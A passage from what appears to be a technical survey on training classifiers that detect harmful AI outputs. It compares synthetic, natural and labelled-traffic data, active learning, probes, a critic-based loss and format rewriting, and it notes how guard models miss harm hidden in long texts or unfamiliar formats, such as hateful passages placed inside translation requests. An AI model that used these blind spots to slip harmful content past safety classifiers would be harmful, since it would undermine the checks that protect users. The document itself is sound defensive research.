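| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Synthetic data helped in most categories, but labelled traffic helped much more. The public data came largely from real posts and web pages, so natural harm from sources other than the traffic was not enough either. Part of the gain from labelled traffic may come from the larger training set.

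Active learning can also miss harm, because it mostly finds harm that the classifier already rates as possible. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) used an early version of IBM's guard model to score 11,000 natural answers, and it flagged only 409. People then labelled 1,000 uncertain answers, 400 from the flagged group and 600 from the unflagged group. The 600 could include harmful answers that the classifier had narrowly missed, but answers it confidently scored as safe could not be selected.

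To collect examples of slanted advice without writing them, a developer could ask a model thousands of career questions that differ only in a name, then have people compare the answers. Belikova and Rykov call errors collected this way semi-natural and warn that they over-represent the kinds of error that the chosen conditions provoke. Nobody has yet tested this method as a source of training data for the classifiers discussed here.

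### Combining a little natural data with a lot of synthetic data

Few developers will find enough natural examples of harm to train on those alone. The bug detectors and the probes for high-stakes conversations both improved when their developers trained them on artificial examples and then on a small set of real ones.

The set's minimum size depends on how varied the harm is. In Checkervarty's experiments, probes for harmful replies and high-stakes situations made half of their eventual improvement with only about 9 to 12 real examples of the right kind. For harmful replies, real examples of other kinds alone typically gave about three-quarters of the full mixture's improvement. A few examples of each kind of harm should therefore be more useful than many of one kind.

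A training set can include many harmless examples even when harmful ones are scarce. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. When they had very few positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the classes balanced.

Some of the natural harm should stay out of training. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* concludes that error on synthetic tests is an unreliable guide to real performance and recommends using real data to validate models and choose between them. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for engineering systems such as wireless networks, and looks for ways to decide whether to use a synthetic dataset with as few real evaluations as possible.

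More synthetic data can also make a classifier worse. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones and gave each the label specified in its prompt. Adding them reduced performance, probably because many labels were wrong. But *ToxiGAN* (2026) found that carefully guided synthetic examples can be as useful as real ones when labelled data is scarce. Both results can be true if synthetic data matters most at the start and label errors matter more once a developer has good real data.

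Unlabelled natural text can help as well. Markov and colleagues added a *critic*, a part of the network that tries to tell training texts from OpenAI's traffic. The rest of the network learns to classify harm while making the critic's job harder. In simplified form, it minimises

classification loss + λ × |average critic score on training texts − average critic score on traffic|

where λ was 0.01. With public and synthetic training data, this raised AUPRC for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.296 and for graphic violence from 0.093 to 0.507, but lowered it for hate from 0.551 to 0.476. Once the training set included labelled traffic, the average benefit was small. With injected data there is an added risk. If half of the training texts are harmful and almost none of the traffic is, making the two look alike could hide the harm itself.

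### Harmless insertions as negative examples

The training set can also include harmless insertions, so that traces of insertion no longer predict the label. These should match the harmful insertions in subject, length, position and style.

Markov and colleagues tried something similar with short sentences, after their classifier confidently labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. Neither the insult nor the word "black" alone then predicted the label. Adding a curated synthetic set that included these sentences raised the figure for hate in the table from 0.417 to 0.551. The set contained both harmful and harmless examples, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless ones. For sentences inserted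 into long answers, this remedy is still only a proposal.

Another approach is to make the traces harder to find. *Fence* (2026) pairs a model that generates training examples with one that tries to tell them from real ones. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) discusses selecting synthetic examples that resemble real data. Both ideas depend on the real examples available for comparison, so if those are mostly blatant, the resulting data will probably be blatant too. Contractors can go beyond the available examples by inserting faults that a current critic misses, as OpenAI's did with code, but their faults may still differ from natural ones.

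### Matching format and length

A classifier may also fail because the harm appears in an unfamiliar format. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as a conversation, a record of an AI agent's actions, and a record of several agents working together. It then trained the smallest version of Qwen3Guard to give the same verdict on every version of a case. F1 rose by an average of 45 percentage points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, and fell by 0.35 points on ordinary prompts and answers. The same method could present injected harm in more formats, but it wouldn't change the harm itself.

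Checking a long text one section at a time can compensate for a classifier's training on short texts. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* placed 94 model-written hateful texts among news articles and asked nine models to translate the result. When Llama Guard 3 checked each request as a whole, between 10% and 79% of the requests still led to a harmful translation, depending on the model. When it checked sections of up to 300 words, at most 3% did. But each extra section is another chance for a false alarm, and a single section of the slanted leadership answer would look even more harmless than the whole answer.

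For models that correct themselves, the mismatch is between the harm others wrote for training and the harm the model writes itself. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers has already reduced this mismatch substantially.
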